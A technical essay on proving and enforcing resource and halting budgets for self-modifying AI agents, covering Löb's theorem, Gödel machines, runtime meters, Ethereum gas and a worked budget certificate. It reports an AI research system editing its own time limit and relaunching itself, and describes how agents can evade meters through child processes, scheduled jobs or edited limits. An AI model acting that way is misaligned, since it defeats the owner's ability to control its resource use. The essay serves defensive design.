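Bhardwaj and colleagues prove a theorem of the same kind for workflows they call bounded-loop graphs. Each node has a worker that attempts a job, a separate check that decides whether the attempt passes, and a limit on attempts. The worker cannot edit the check. A node that uses up its attempts may trigger a repair, in which the work goes back to an earlier node, and that node and every node that depends on it run again with all their attempts restored.

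A repair has to restore a node's attempts, since a node with none left could not redo its job. But restoring them raises the count used to prove that the node would halt. The workflow therefore has a second limit, R, on the number of repairs in the whole run, and nothing restores R.

The proof uses the pair (repairs left, attempts left in all nodes together). An attempt lowers the second number. A repair may raise the second number but lowers the first, so the pair falls in lexicographic order. Starting a node changes neither number, but each node starts at most once between two repairs, so such steps cannot go on for ever by themselves. The run therefore ends. The repairs divide it into at most R + 1 rounds, and in each round no node exceeds its own limit, so

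total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × (sum of the attempt limits).

For four nodes in a row, A to D, with five attempts each and R = 2, the bound is 3 × 20 = 60 attempts. A run reaches it if A, B and C pass only on their fifth attempts, D fails all five, and both repairs go back to A.

If D can send work back only to C, each repair restores at most 10 attempts, and the total cannot exceed 20 + 10 + 10 = 40. Bhardwaj and colleagues keep the looser formula because an owner can compute it from the declared limits without tracing the dependencies between nodes.

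If each node had its own limit on repairs, two nodes could repair each other forever, but only if a repair restored the repair limits along with the attempts. Suppose P and Q may each request one repair. P fails and uses its repair, which restarts Q with Q's repair restored. Q then fails and uses its repair, which restarts P with P's repair restored, so the cycle can repeat. If nothing restored these limits, the exchange would end after two repairs.

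The paper's workflow rules exclude this pair because a node may send work back only to a node it depends on, and P and Q cannot each depend on the other. But a single node could still cause an endless loop. When D sends work back to A, D also runs again because it depends on A. If each rerun restored D's repair limit, D could keep sending work back forever.

If B, C and D each had a separate limit of two repairs, and nothing restored those limits, the run would still be guaranteed to end, but it could take longer. It could have six repairs and therefore seven rounds, with up to 140 attempts instead of 60.

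A process that crashes and restarts loses any count it kept in memory, which can accidentally reset a limit on repairs. The scheduler that Bhardwaj and colleagues built therefore counts past repairs from a log on disk. When they removed this safeguard to see whether their tests would detect the change, the test never finished. An agent that replaces itself may start a new process for every version, so its count of replacements needs the same protection.

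In the theorem, a replacement counts as a repair that restores everything. With R = 12 and limits totaling 330 calls per version, the formula again gives 13 × 330 = 4,290. The theorem assumes that the nodes and their limits stay the same, but a successor may have a different workflow. The bound still holds if a program outside the agent rejects any successor whose limits total more than 330. The theorem also assumes that each attempt and check ends, and that no node is left waiting for a person's approval.

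### Measures that prove an end but give no number

The values of a ranking function can be ordinals, which extend the whole numbers past infinity. The first ordinal after all the whole numbers is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω·2 and eventually ω². Ordinals work as values because no sequence of them decreases forever.

Every ordinal below ω is a whole number, so a measure that starts at ω can fall to any whole number n at its first step. At most n steps then remain. The measure therefore guarantees that the chain ends but doesn't give a budget, because no number fixed before the run is large enough for every possible n.

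An agent has a measure like this if its first version reads the tasks and then chooses how many successors there will be. If the measure starts at ω·2, the agent can choose a second number when the first runs out. If it starts at ω², the agent first chooses how many times it may choose. The example agent's triple would start at ω²·12 + ω·11 + 30 if its versions could set their own numbers of tasks and calls. Because those numbers are fixed at 11 and 30, it starts at 4,290 instead.

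An owner can turn such a certificate into a budget by refusing any choice above a limit, such as 12, so that the measure starts at a whole number.

Without such a limit, even a simple program can run for an extremely long time. In an example Reuben Goodstein described in 1944, the first round writes a number as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way, then replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts one. The next round writes the result with powers of 3, replaces every 3 with a 4 and subtracts one, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it goes 4, 26, 41, 60 and keeps growing for a very long time, but reaches zero after more than 10^121,000,000 steps. The proof that it reaches zero replaces the base with ω wherever it appears, which gives a sequence of ordinals that falls in every round.

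In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved that Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, cannot prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches zero. A successor that computes these sequences halts on every input, but a checker that accepts only proofs from those axioms cannot certify that it does. An agent might therefore have a good reason to use a different checker.

### Replacing the checker

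A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its code, including the part that searches for proofs and checks them, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful (Schmidhuber, *Gödel Machines*, 2003). Its initial program contains a problem solver, a proof searcher and axioms that describe the hardware, the program itself, the environment and the utility function.

The search goes through these steps:

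1. The machine runs short programs that write proofs. They can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so they cannot insert an invalid step.
2. The search proceeds in phases. Each proof-writing program has a step limit, which doubles from one phase to the next.
3. The machine looks for a replacement program together with a proof of a "target theorem". The theorem states that switching to the replacement at a certain time gives higher utility than continuing to search.
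4. When it finds such a proof in time, it runs the replacement, which may overwrite everything else.

Schmidhuber proves that such a switch is better than waiting for any alternative. The option of continuing to search already includes every replacement the machine might find later, so the target theorem compares the switch with all of them at once. This result assumes the axioms are consistent. The machine must also skip any improvement it cannot prove is an improvement.

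The search has no final phase, so if no target theorem has a proof, the machine searches until its lifetime ends. Schmidhuber leaves open whether anyone knows that lifetime in advance. However, the hardware updates the variable that holds the clock time, and no replacement program can overwrite it.

### Löb's theorem and trust in successors

To install a faster checker that uses the same axioms, the machine would need to prove that whatever the new checker accepts is true, which amounts to proving that its own axioms lead only to truths. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem restricts such proofs. Let T be a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic, and let φ be any statement. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T already proves φ.

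The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ".
2. Let S be T with the added axiom that φ is false. Then S proves that T does not prove φ.
3. If T does not prove φ, adding "φ is false" to T causes no contradiction. So S proves that S is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, S must be inconsistent.
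5. Adding "φ is false" to T therefore leads to a contradiction, which means that T proves φ.

Let φ be the statement that `while True: pass` halts. If T proved "if T proves that this program halts, then it halts" for every program, then by Löb's theorem T would also prove φ, even though the loop never halts. T would then be useless as a basis for halting certificates.

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described what this means for an agent that has to approve its own successors, and called it the Löbian obstacle. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) analyzes it for an agent with two parts. A suggester, which nobody has to trust, proposes an action and a proof in T that the action is at least as good as some default. A verifier checks the proof. The agent takes the action if the proof is valid, and the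 default otherwise.

Now let the proposed action be the installation of a successor with the same design, whose default is at least as good as the present one. The case for it seems easy to make:

1. The successor will take either its default action or an action for which it has a valid proof.
2. If there is a valid proof that an action is at least as good as the default, then it is.
3. So the successor will do at least as well as its default.

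A person who trusts T accepts the second step, but the agent has to prove it in T, and Löb's theorem blocks that proof if the successor also uses T. Adding the step to T as an axiom is worse, because the enlarged theory would then have to assert its own soundness. It would prove that every possible action is at least as good as the default, so the agent would approve any action.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the Gödel machine faces the same obstacle, and also a second form of it. To switch, the machine has to prove that switching is strictly better than continuing with its present checker. But it cannot prove that this checker is consistent, and an inconsistent checker might by luck approve the best program of all. The machine therefore cannot rule out that continuing would be better.

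This second objection doesn't seem to cover every case. In Schmidhuber's example, the machine earns its reward by pressing a lever repeatedly, but its initial program is still in a long set-up phase that earns nothing. If every step of waiting loses a reward that no later program can recover, switching is better than waiting, no matter what the old checker might approve.

### A finite supply of rewrites

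The obstacle disappears if each successor uses a weaker theory than its predecessor. Let T0 be ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. T1 adds axioms to T0 stating that whatever T0 proves is true, T2 does the same for T1, and so on. An agent that uses T7 can prove the second step of the argument for a successor that uses T6. This allows seven rewrites, after which the agent uses T0 and cannot justify another in this way.

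Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfactory because they want an agent that can go on improving. For an owner with a budget, the theory's index is another measure over the chain, and it falls by one with each rewrite. The example agent would need to start with T12 for its 12 successors. When the theories run out, the last version can't justify a replacement, but it can keep running.

An agent could also start with the axioms of all these theories together and then approve a successor that uses T7, T1,000 or any other theory on the list. The number of further rewrites would be finite, but nobody could state it beforehand, as with a measure that starts at ω.

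A reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *consolidated public reviews* describes a software prototype of such a tower, which can reason about a program that checks proofs about programs that check proofs, and so on. How deep the tower can go depends on how large an infinite set the user is willing to assume exists.

A limit on proof length gives another finite supply. There are only finitely many proofs of up to n symbols. If one proves φ, then T proves φ, and if none does, T proves that by checking each case. Either way, T proves "if φ has a proof of at most n symbols, then φ". The agent can therefore justify a successor that accepts only proofs of that length. But a justification that lists all the short proofs is far longer than n symbols, so with this method each version must have a much lower length limit than the one before it.

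Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found an infinite sequence of theories in which each theory proves the next consistent. But Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, notes that the theories in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's sequence are unsound, meaning they prove some false statements even though they never contradict themselves.

Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that no sequence of this kind avoids the problem. Every theory in such a sequence has only nonstandard models, meaning that it is true only of number systems with extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary whole number. Such a theory can prove that a run ends when it never does, because the number of steps can be one of these extra numbers.

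### The procrastination paradox and deadlines

The paradox that gave Yudkowsky's note its title shows how this can happen. An agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait. It reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so it doesn't need to press it now. The same reasoning applies at every step, so nobody ever presses the button.

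If pressing the button stands for ending the chain, this is the same non-halting chain, in which each version leaves the ending to its successor. Each version's reasoning depends on trusting its successor's proofs. An agent that uses ZFC throughout cannot establish that trust, so it presses the button at once. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the paradox, and warn that any way around the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

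A deadline makes the reasoning valid. If the chain has at most 13 versions, the thirteenth cannot leave the button to a successor. If its code then presses the button, the twelfth can verify this by reading the code, the eleventh can rely on the twelfth, and so on back to the first. Every version before the last may still put off the task, but some version will press the button. The last version must have enough budget left to press it, and no version may move the deadline, because the paradox would return if each version could add one more successor.

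Fallenstein found another solution by restricting what each theory proves about the next. In his infinite sequence of sound theories, each theory proves the next one sound only for claims of the form "at every step, a given property holds", where a computer can check each step. An agent that uses these theories can justify an unlimited number of rewrites.

A budget claim has the required form because "the run is never still going after B steps" is a claim about every step. "The run halts eventually" doesn't have this form because it is a claim that a halting step exists, with no limit on when it occurs. A self-modifying agent could therefore use this method to pass on trust in a fixed budget through any number of versions, but not trust that the run will eventually halt.

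Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to rewards that are weighted less the later they come. If the weights have a known total, the agent can calculate the most that all rewards after a given step could add. It can then express a comparison of two infinite futures as a series of checks on finite stretches of time.

### Replies that drop the proof or fix the checker

Other researchers have tried to avoid the obstacle by replacing proof with probability. Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically, but he did not show that such agents would keep their properties from one version to the next. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. The results cover several forms of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have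 chosen before making its observations.

The procrastination paradox can remain even when a system uses probabilities to get around Löb's theorem. Fallenstein and Soares report that one such system, by Paul Christiano and colleagues, was subject to the paradox in almost the same form.

A commenter in the forum thread *seeking collaborators* suggests assuming that the learning algorithm has a fixed "meta level", while the rest of the system may become very powerful. In the example agent, the fixed part would be an admission check that no version can replace. The owner would decide once whether to trust the check's axioms, and no version would have to prove them sound.

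Practical systems inspired by the Gödel machine have dropped the proofs. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, describes coding agents that edit their own code, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The paper finds that an agent's benchmark score doesn't reliably indicate how much further it can improve, so the method evaluates agents by the performance of their descendants instead. Löb's theorem is no obstacle to a system that proves nothing about its successors, but such a system needs some other guarantee that the chain of replacements will end.

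### Milawa, a prover that replaces its own checker

Milawa is a theorem prover that can replace its own proof checker. Jared Davis built it at the University of Texas at Austin and described it in his 2009 dissertation. It starts with a small checker that accepts only the most basic steps of reasoning, which makes proofs very long. A user can write a new checker that accepts larger steps, but Milawa installs it only after the current checker has accepted a proof that any statement the new checker accepts also has a proof the original checker would accept. The new checker then takes over and can check the proof for the next one. Davis used this process to install a series of increasingly powerful checkers.

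Löb's theorem doesn't block these replacements because the claim is only that the new checker accepts nothing beyond what the old axioms prove, not that those axioms prove only true statements. The last checker in the series can therefore certify no more statements than the first could in principle, although it needs far shorter proofs. An agent that followed this rule could make its admission check faster, but it could not move to stronger axioms to certify a program that computes Goodstein sequences.

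Trust in the axioms has to come from elsewhere. Magnus Myreen, who verified the just-in-time compiler mentioned earlier, and Davis later used a separate prover, HOL4, to prove that Milawa is sound, down to the machine code that runs it. HOL4's logic is stronger than Milawa's, so this resembles one step in the sequence of theories, where T1 is used to justify trust in T0.

Like ACL2, Milawa accepts a recursive function only with a proof that some measure decreases on each recursive call. The replacement checkers are functions of this kind, so each halts on every proof it receives. But the rule for installing them doesn't limit how many can be installed. In Davis's work, a person decided when the series was complete. An exact copy of the current checker satisfies the rule, so an agent that controlled its own replacements could install copies forever, unless each installation lowered a count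 that the agent could not raise.

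## Enforcing a budget while the agent runs

The bounds on loops and on the chain of versions rely on counts that no version of the agent can raise. The meter has to keep those counts while the agent runs and stop it at the limit.

### Why a meter can enforce a budget but not eventual halting

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, in which a program that has halted repeats its last state forever. They define two kinds of claim about runs:

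- A safety property says that some bad event never happens. If a run breaks it, there is a definite point at which this happens, and nothing the program does later can repair it.
- A liveness property says that some good event happens eventually. However a run has gone so far, it can still continue in a way that makes the claim true.

"The run takes at most 1,000 steps" is a safety property, because step 1,001 permanently violates it. "The run halts eventually" is a liveness property. An agent that has looped for a year could still stop at the next step, so no record of the run so far can disprove the claim.

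Some monitors observe only the steps a program has taken and can do nothing but stop it. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proves that any policy such a monitor can enforce must be a safety property, so it cannot cut off exactly the runs that would never end. But a monitor that enforces a stricter policy also enforces every looser one that follows from it. A limit of 1,000 steps therefore makes every run halt, though it also cuts off some runs that would have halted later.

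A monitor can't enforce some safety properties either. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. Stopping the program doesn't stop time, so the wait goes on. If the rule counts execution steps instead, stopping the program stops the count. A clock can ensure that the example agent does no work after 72 hours, but not that it delivers anything by then. The clock must also be able to stop everything working for the agent, which may include a job on somebody else's server.

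### What the meter counts, and how often

A budget for one resource doesn't limit the others. The example agent has limits only on tokens and hours, so a test suite could fill the disk in its first ten minutes without exceeding either limit. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, propose giving each agent several limits, for example 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, 10 rounds and $5, and ending the run when it reaches any one of them.

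Tokens are hard to meter because the total for a model call is known only when the call returns, so Ye and Tan's monitor checks between calls. In one of their trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it. They present this as evidence that enforcement works as designed. The monitor did stop a runaway agent, but an owner with a hard limit of 40,000 tokens would have been 40% over it.

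If each call uses at most m tokens and p calls can run at once, an agent whose usage is checked after each call can exceed its budget by almost p × m tokens. The example agent makes one call at a time, so it could exceed its budget of 100 million tokens by just under 20,000. With 1,000 calls at once, it could exceed the budget by nearly 20 million.

Reserving tokens beforehand avoids this:

```
before a call that may use up to m tokens:
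    if left < m: stop the agent
    left = left - m
after the call, which used u tokens:
    left = left + (m - u)
```

The total then never exceeds the budget, as long as m really is a maximum. The harness can count the tokens it sends, and most providers let the caller cap the length of the reply. Ye and Tan would like providers to guarantee such reservations themselves. However, the meter may stop the agent too early. With 19,000 tokens left, it blocks a call that may use up to 20,000, even if the call would have needed only 5,000.

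Enforcing a time limit requires a separate timer that can interrupt an action. Ye and Tan's monitor checks the elapsed time before each action, so if an action hangs, the next check never runs.

Even a crude check is much better than none. Ye and Tan cite a report that in late 2025 two agents in a research system spent eleven days asking each other for clarification, at a cost of $47,000. The system had no budget, and nobody was monitoring its costs. The account is second-hand. If the cost built up evenly, it came to about $178 an hour, and an hourly check against a $500 limit would have ended the loop after three hours, at about $534.

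### Where the meter sits

In August 2024, Sakana AI described several incidents with The AI Scientist, its automated research system. When experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, it added a command that made its script relaunch itself, and the number of processes grew until a person intervened. It also once saved a copy of its model at every training step, using nearly a terabyte of storage. Sakana AI recommended running the system in a container with restricted internet access and limited storage.

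Such incidents can happen without any intention to escape control. The system was trying to get experiments to finish, and the time limit was in code that it could edit. Schneider requires that a program be unable to change its monitor and that the monitor observe everything the program does. The step counter in `run` must also meet both conditions.

The possible places for a meter differ in what they can count and in how they fail:

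| Place | What it can count | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model's prompt | Whatever the harness reports | The model exceeds the stated budget |
| The agent's own harness | Model calls and tool runs | A version edits the harness |
| A gateway that holds the only key to the model | Tokens and money | The agent obtains another key |
| The operating system | Processor time, memory, processes | Work moves to another machine |

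Telling the model how much of its budget remains can still help it plan. Ye and Tan call this soft enforcement and combine it with a monitor outside the agent. They note that earlier research found that models often exceed a tight token budget stated in the prompt.

Schneider also describes merging the monitor into the program. A tool inserts checks into the machine code, along with variables that only the inserted code can reach. For a self-modifying agent, a tool outside the agent would have to insert the checks into every successor, and no version could be allowed to run without them.

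### Processes, scheduled jobs and other agents

An agent can escape a limit without touching the meter if the work it starts gets a fresh count. Linux's ordinary limit on processor time applies to each process separately. A child process inherits the limit, but its count starts at zero, so a script that keeps relaunching itself may never reach the limit. Linux control groups solve this by treating a process and all its descendants as one unit, so the meter can add up their processor time and kill them all at once.

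A scheduled job can escape even a control group, because the system's scheduler, not the agent, starts it. The job may also start after the agent has stopped. The owner must either deny the agent access to the scheduler or have the scheduler count each job's resource use against the agent's budget and cancel the remaining jobs when the run ends.

Bubble, a tool for building web applications, gives each job scheduled by another job a depth one greater than that of the job that scheduled it, and by default the chain stops at a depth of 10. But Bubble's *Infinite recursion protection* explains that if one job schedules 1,000 others, all of them run, because each has a depth of only 1. If each of those could schedule 1,000 more, and so on for 10 levels, there would be more than 10^30 jobs. A depth limit makes the tree of jobs finite only if each job can schedule finitely many others, and it gives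 a useful budget only if that number is small.

Calls between agents raise the same problem. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a turn is one model call plus any tools it runs. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes a handoff, in which one agent passes the conversation to another within the same loop, so both agents share one count of turns. An agent called as a tool starts a separate run with its own count. If each run is limited to 10 turns and the outer agent calls an inner agent once per turn, the total can reach 10 + 10 × 10 = 110 turns.

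### Gas on Ethereum

Ethereum, a network whose computers all run the same programs and keep a shared record of the results, has metered code from strangers since 2015. Without a limit, anyone could block the whole network with an endless loop. According to the network's documentation page *Gas and fees*, each operation is measured in units called gas. The sender of a transaction sets a gas limit, and the network reserves that much gas before the program starts.

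Suppose the gas limit is 50,000. Starting the transaction uses 21,000 gas, and writing a number to a new place in permanent storage uses 22,100, while placing a value in short-term memory uses only a few units. A program that stores one number uses just over 43,100 gas, and the sender gets back the rest. With a limit of 40,000, the program would stop at the storage write. The network would undo all the program's changes, but the sender would still pay for all 40,000 units.

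Gas works like the step counter in `run`, except that some steps use more gas than others. The network can calculate how much gas each operation needs before executing it, so the total never exceeds the limit.

The meter limits real resources only if its charges reflect the resources each operation uses. In 2016 attackers slowed the Ethereum network with operations that used little gas but required slow reads from disk. *EIP-150* (Buterin, 2016) raised the gas charges for these operations. For example, the charge for looking up the size of another program's code went from 20 gas to 700. A limit of 5.5 million gas would have allowed 275,000 such lookups at the old rate and only 7,857 at the new one. An owner who meters only tokens makes a similar mistake, because the meter then charges nothing for running a tool.

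Buterin's proposal also changed what happens when one program calls another. The calling program pays for the call from its own gas, and it can pass on at most all but one 64th of what it has left:

most gas passed on = N − ⌊N/64⌋, where N is the gas left.

A program with 64,000 gas left can pass at most 63,000 to a program it calls, keeping at least 1,000. The second program can pass at most 62,016 to a third. Unused gas goes back to the caller and no call creates new gas, so the whole tree of calls stays within the limit the sender set.

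The rule was meant to limit how deeply calls can nest. Ethereum had allowed at most 1,024 levels, and an attacker could start a program so close to that limit that the program's own calls failed. Under the new rule, gas runs out long before calls reach that depth. Buterin put the practical maximum at about 340 levels, by which point less than 0.5% of the gas is left, even before subtracting the gas the calls themselves use.

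The rule also leaves the caller some gas if the called program uses up its share, but this reserve may be too small to be useful. A program with a million gas before a call keeps 15,625, which is not enough to record the failure in new storage. To do that, it would need about 1.41 million gas before the call.

Nested calls can also make a resource cheaper than intended. According to Ethereum's *Proposals to adjust memory gas costs*, a program that uses L 32-byte blocks of working memory pays ⌊L²/512⌋ + 3L gas. The squared term is meant to discourage heavy use, but each call has its own memory. Using 10,000 blocks therefore costs 225,312 gas in a single program, but only 49,530 when split evenly across ten nested calls. This means the limit on nesting also limits memory. The same document calls this combination "needlessly complicated" and says it punishes ordinary users too much and attackers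 too little.

### Dividing a budget among agents

An Ethereum program waits while the program it has called runs, so it can pass on almost all its gas. Agents that work in parallel must instead divide the budget. Ye and Tan require that the sub-budgets an agent hands out never add up to more than its own budget. The same rule applies when a worker agent divides its share among helpers. They suggest holding back 10–15% for coordination and unexpected resource use, and returning what finished workers leave unused to a common pool.

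With 100,000 tokens and a 10% reserve, three workers can receive 30,000 each. If one finishes after using 18,000, its remaining 12,000 go into the pool, which then holds 22,000. The meter must not return those 12,000 until the worker and everything it started have stopped. Otherwise a helper still running could use tokens that the pool has already given to another worker.

Ye and Tan tested the rule on 50 research topics, with three agents working one after another on each, and report no violations, meaning that the allocations never added up to more than the total. Not every agent stayed within its share, since the agent that used 56,000 tokens instead of 40,000 was in this experiment. If the other two agents had been allocated the other 60,000 tokens and used them all, the total would have been 116,000, which is 16,000 over budget and more than a 15% reserve would have covered.

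In the other main experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another reviewed it. The agents used an average of 3,461 tokens per problem with a budget and 34,606 without one. They solved 52.9% of the problems with a budget and 60.0% without one, a difference that could be due to chance. The token meter probably contributed little to the 90% reduction in tokens, because the budget was 50,000 tokens and typical use was far below that. The agents with a budget were also limited to three rounds instead of six, and their prompts included the remaining budget. Each of their model calls used about a fifth as many tokens, which suggests that the prompts made a large difference.

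Dividing a token budget among agents doesn't limit their number if an agent can start others without using tokens. Deducting a fixed number of tokens for each new agent solves this, much as Ethereum deducts 21,000 gas for starting a transaction. If 10,000 tokens were deducted for each new agent or successor, a budget of 100 million would allow at most 10,000 of them, including copies that never call the model.

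### Loops without a limit in published projects

The 68 unbounded loops that Hou and colleagues confirmed in agent projects show how developers go wrong in practice.

| Kind of loop | Number |
|---|---|
| Retries after an error or a rejected result | 17 |
| Repeated tool requests | 16 |
| Conversations between agents | 14 |
| Cycles in a workflow | 9 |
| Messages that trigger the agent again | 7 |
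| Repeated runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 |

In a project called LiteRAG, an inner retry loop requests a plan from the model until the reply parses, and an outer loop starts again whenever the plan is rejected. Neither loop has a limit. Limiting only the inner loop to five attempts would not guarantee that the program halts, because each new round of the outer loop would restart the count. In an NVIDIA project, the harness responds to an empty reply by adding the message "Respond with a real output" to the history and calling the model again, with no limit on the number of retries.

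The analyser extracts the loops, model calls, tool calls, state changes and limits from the source code. It also includes descriptions of eight agent frameworks, because a loop may exist only because of how a developer has connected tools or agents. From this it builds a graph of which elements can lead to which others, and searches for sets of elements that can all reach one another, since a run can go round such a set repeatedly. It counts a limit only if the limit constrains the path that repeats.

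This search produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. The language model GPT-5.5 filtered out all but 74, which the researchers reviewed by hand. The six false alarms had limits, but in places the analyser couldn't interpret, such as one framework's default limit of three iterations.

Of the analyser's 74 reported loops, 68 were confirmed as real, a precision of 91.9%. Its recall, the share of all real loops that it found, is unknown. Hou and colleagues reviewed further alerts from two language-model tools and found seven loops that the analyser had missed, so its recall is at most 68 out of 75, or about 91%. It could be far lower, because they ran those tools only on the 264 projects where the analyser already had candidates, and nobody checked the other 6,285 for missed loops. The filter was also inconsistent, keeping 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops in three runs on the same candidates.

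Ye and Tan compared eight frameworks and found that all offer timeouts and a maximum number of iterations, but none has a rule for dividing a budget among agents. According to Tessl's *Core agents*, version 0.6.0 of the OpenAI Agents SDK has a default limit of 10 turns. LangGraph, which represents an agent as a graph of steps, also has a default limit. Its developer, LangChain, advises people whose graphs reach the limit to check for an endless loop or, if the graph is simply complex, to raise the limit, for example to 1,000.

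Such settings are easy to misread. LangGraph's limit, for example, counts supersteps, as a reply to nirgi explains in the LangChain forum thread *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?* Several parts of the graph can run in parallel within one superstep, so 1,000 supersteps may involve many more than 1,000 model calls. These limits are also part of the harness, so a certificate can't rely on them unless something outside the agent fixes their values.

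### Stopping safely

When an Ethereum program runs out of gas, the network undoes its changes, but an agent's owner usually has no such protection. Stopping an agent when it reaches its budget can leave a file half written, a database locked or a rented server running. If the agent is stopped just after sending a payment request, it may never receive the reply, and its records then won't show whether the payment went through.

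Careful design limits the damage. The agent can work on a copy of the files, and the harness can replace the originals in one step once the task is complete. For actions outside the machine, the harness can record each action before taking it and give each request a unique number so that the receiving service can ignore repeats. If the meter stops the example agent while it is overwriting its own files with a successor, the result may be a mixture of two versions that never went through an admission check. Writing the successor to a separate folder and then changing a single pointer to it avoids this.

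The partial result may be lost as well. LangGraph raises an error when it reaches its limit, and nirgi reports that the caller then doesn't receive what the agent had produced. Harnesses can save the results after every step so that a cut-off loses only the last step's work.

Some systems can't simply stop. A drone that halts in mid-air, for example, will crash. Engineers handle this with a fallback controller, an arrangement Lui Sha described in 2001. A complex controller normally runs the system, with a backup simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. A monitor switches to the backup while there is still time for it to bring the system to a safe state. For a coding agent, the fallback can be a short program that cancels scheduled jobs, shuts down rented servers, releases locks and restores the last accepted version. It should not call the language model, since its running time would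 then depend on the model's replies.

The switch to the safe stop has to happen before the budget runs out. If the next action may use up to m of a resource and the safe stop may use up to r, the meter should allow the action only if at least m + r is left. Suppose the example agent's safe stop takes at most five minutes and a model call takes at most two. The meter must then allow no new call after 71 hours and 53 minutes. A tool that can run for an hour has to start at least an hour and five minutes before the end, or have a shorter time limit. The agent must not be able to use the reserve r for its ordinary work, because the reserve might then be gone by the time of the safe stop.

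The clean-up needs a limit too, because it can hang like any other program. On Linux, a program can catch SIGTERM, a request to terminate, and tidy up before it exits, but it can't catch or ignore SIGKILL, which kills it. A meter can send SIGTERM, wait a fixed time and then send SIGKILL to everything still running in the agent's control group. The owner then knows when the local processes end, even if the clean-up fails, but must still check for any servers or payments that the clean-up didn't stop.

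## A budget certificate worked through and audited

A meter can force the example agent to stop at its limits, but the owner also needs to know before the run whether the planned work fits within them. To find out, someone has to derive the totals from the smaller limits and record what each limit depends on. Suppose an ordinary program outside the agent, called the supervisor, starts each version, hands out the tasks and keeps the counts. All model calls go through a gateway that holds the only key to the model.

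### The certificate line by line

In the table below, a proved line follows from other lines by arithmetic. An enforced line has a mechanism outside the agent that stops the work at the limit. An assumed line has neither kind of support.

| Line | Value | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in one call | 20,000 | Enforced | The gateway counts the prompt and caps the reply |
| Time for one call | 120 seconds | Enforced | A timer in the gateway ends the call |
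| Calls for one task, or for writing one successor | 30 | Enforced | The supervisor's counter |
| Successors | 12 | Enforced | A count that falls with every draft |
| Calls in the whole run | 4,260 | Proved | The two counts above and the 10 trial tasks |
| Tokens in the whole run | 85.2 million | Proved | 4,260 × 20,000 |
| Time for all calls, one after another | 142 hours | Proved | 4,260 × 120 seconds |
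| Time for tools, tests and the supervisor | None | Assumed | Nothing limits it |
| Changes by the agent to the counters, gateway or clock | None | Assumed | File permissions work as intended |
| Tokens beyond what the provider reports | None | Assumed | The provider counts correctly and obeys the cap |

All 13 versions go through a trial, and the first 12 also write a successor, so the number of calls is at most

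13 × 10 × 30 + 12 × 30 = 3,900 + 360 = 4,260.

These calls use at most 85.2 million tokens, 14.8 million below the budget. But they can take 511,200 seconds, or 142 hours, which exceeds the 72-hour budget.

A clock that kills everything after 72 hours would still halt the run on time. But if every call took the full 120 seconds, each version would need 11 hours, and the clock would stop the seventh version six hours into its ten-hour trial. Only six of the 13 versions the owner paid for would have finished their trials.

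### Fitting the run into 72 hours

With s successors, there are s + 1 trials of 300 calls each and s drafts of 30 calls each, which makes 330s + 300 calls. At two minutes per call, they take 11s + 10 hours. This stays within 72 hours only if s is at most 5.6, so the owner can allow up to five successors.

| Successors | Calls | Tokens | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,950 | 39 million | 65 |
| 6 | 2,280 | 45.6 million | 76 |
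| 12 | 4,260 | 85.2 million | 142 |

Cutting the trial to four tasks would fit all 12 successors into 64 hours, but a version that hangs on 5% of tasks would then pass its trial 81% of the time instead of 60%. Running the 10 trial tasks at the same time would reduce the total for 12 successors to 25 hours, if the tasks don't interfere with one another and the provider can answer ten calls at once within 120 seconds. The simplest repair is to reduce the number of successors to five and change nothing else, which leaves seven hours for everything except model calls.

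### Edits, retries and restarts

The first thing to check is who can change the limit of 30 calls. If the number is in a file that the agent may edit, the fourth version could raise it to 60 for its successors. The last two versions could then make up to 1,260 calls instead of 630, and the whole run could take 2,580 calls and 86 hours. If the fourth version deleted the limit instead, only the token meter and the clock would guarantee that the run ends.

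The totals also depend on what counts as a call. Suppose the supervisor counts a call when the agent requests it, and an underlying software library repeats a failed request up to twice. Thirty counted calls can then be 90 real ones, which raises the totals to 117 million tokens and 195 hours. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 110 reports of missing or broken budgets from public agent projects, including 63 confirmed overruns. Retry loops were the largest group, with 27 reports. Khan searched for such failures, so the numbers don't show how often they happen. Two people sorting the reports by cause also agreed only moderately.

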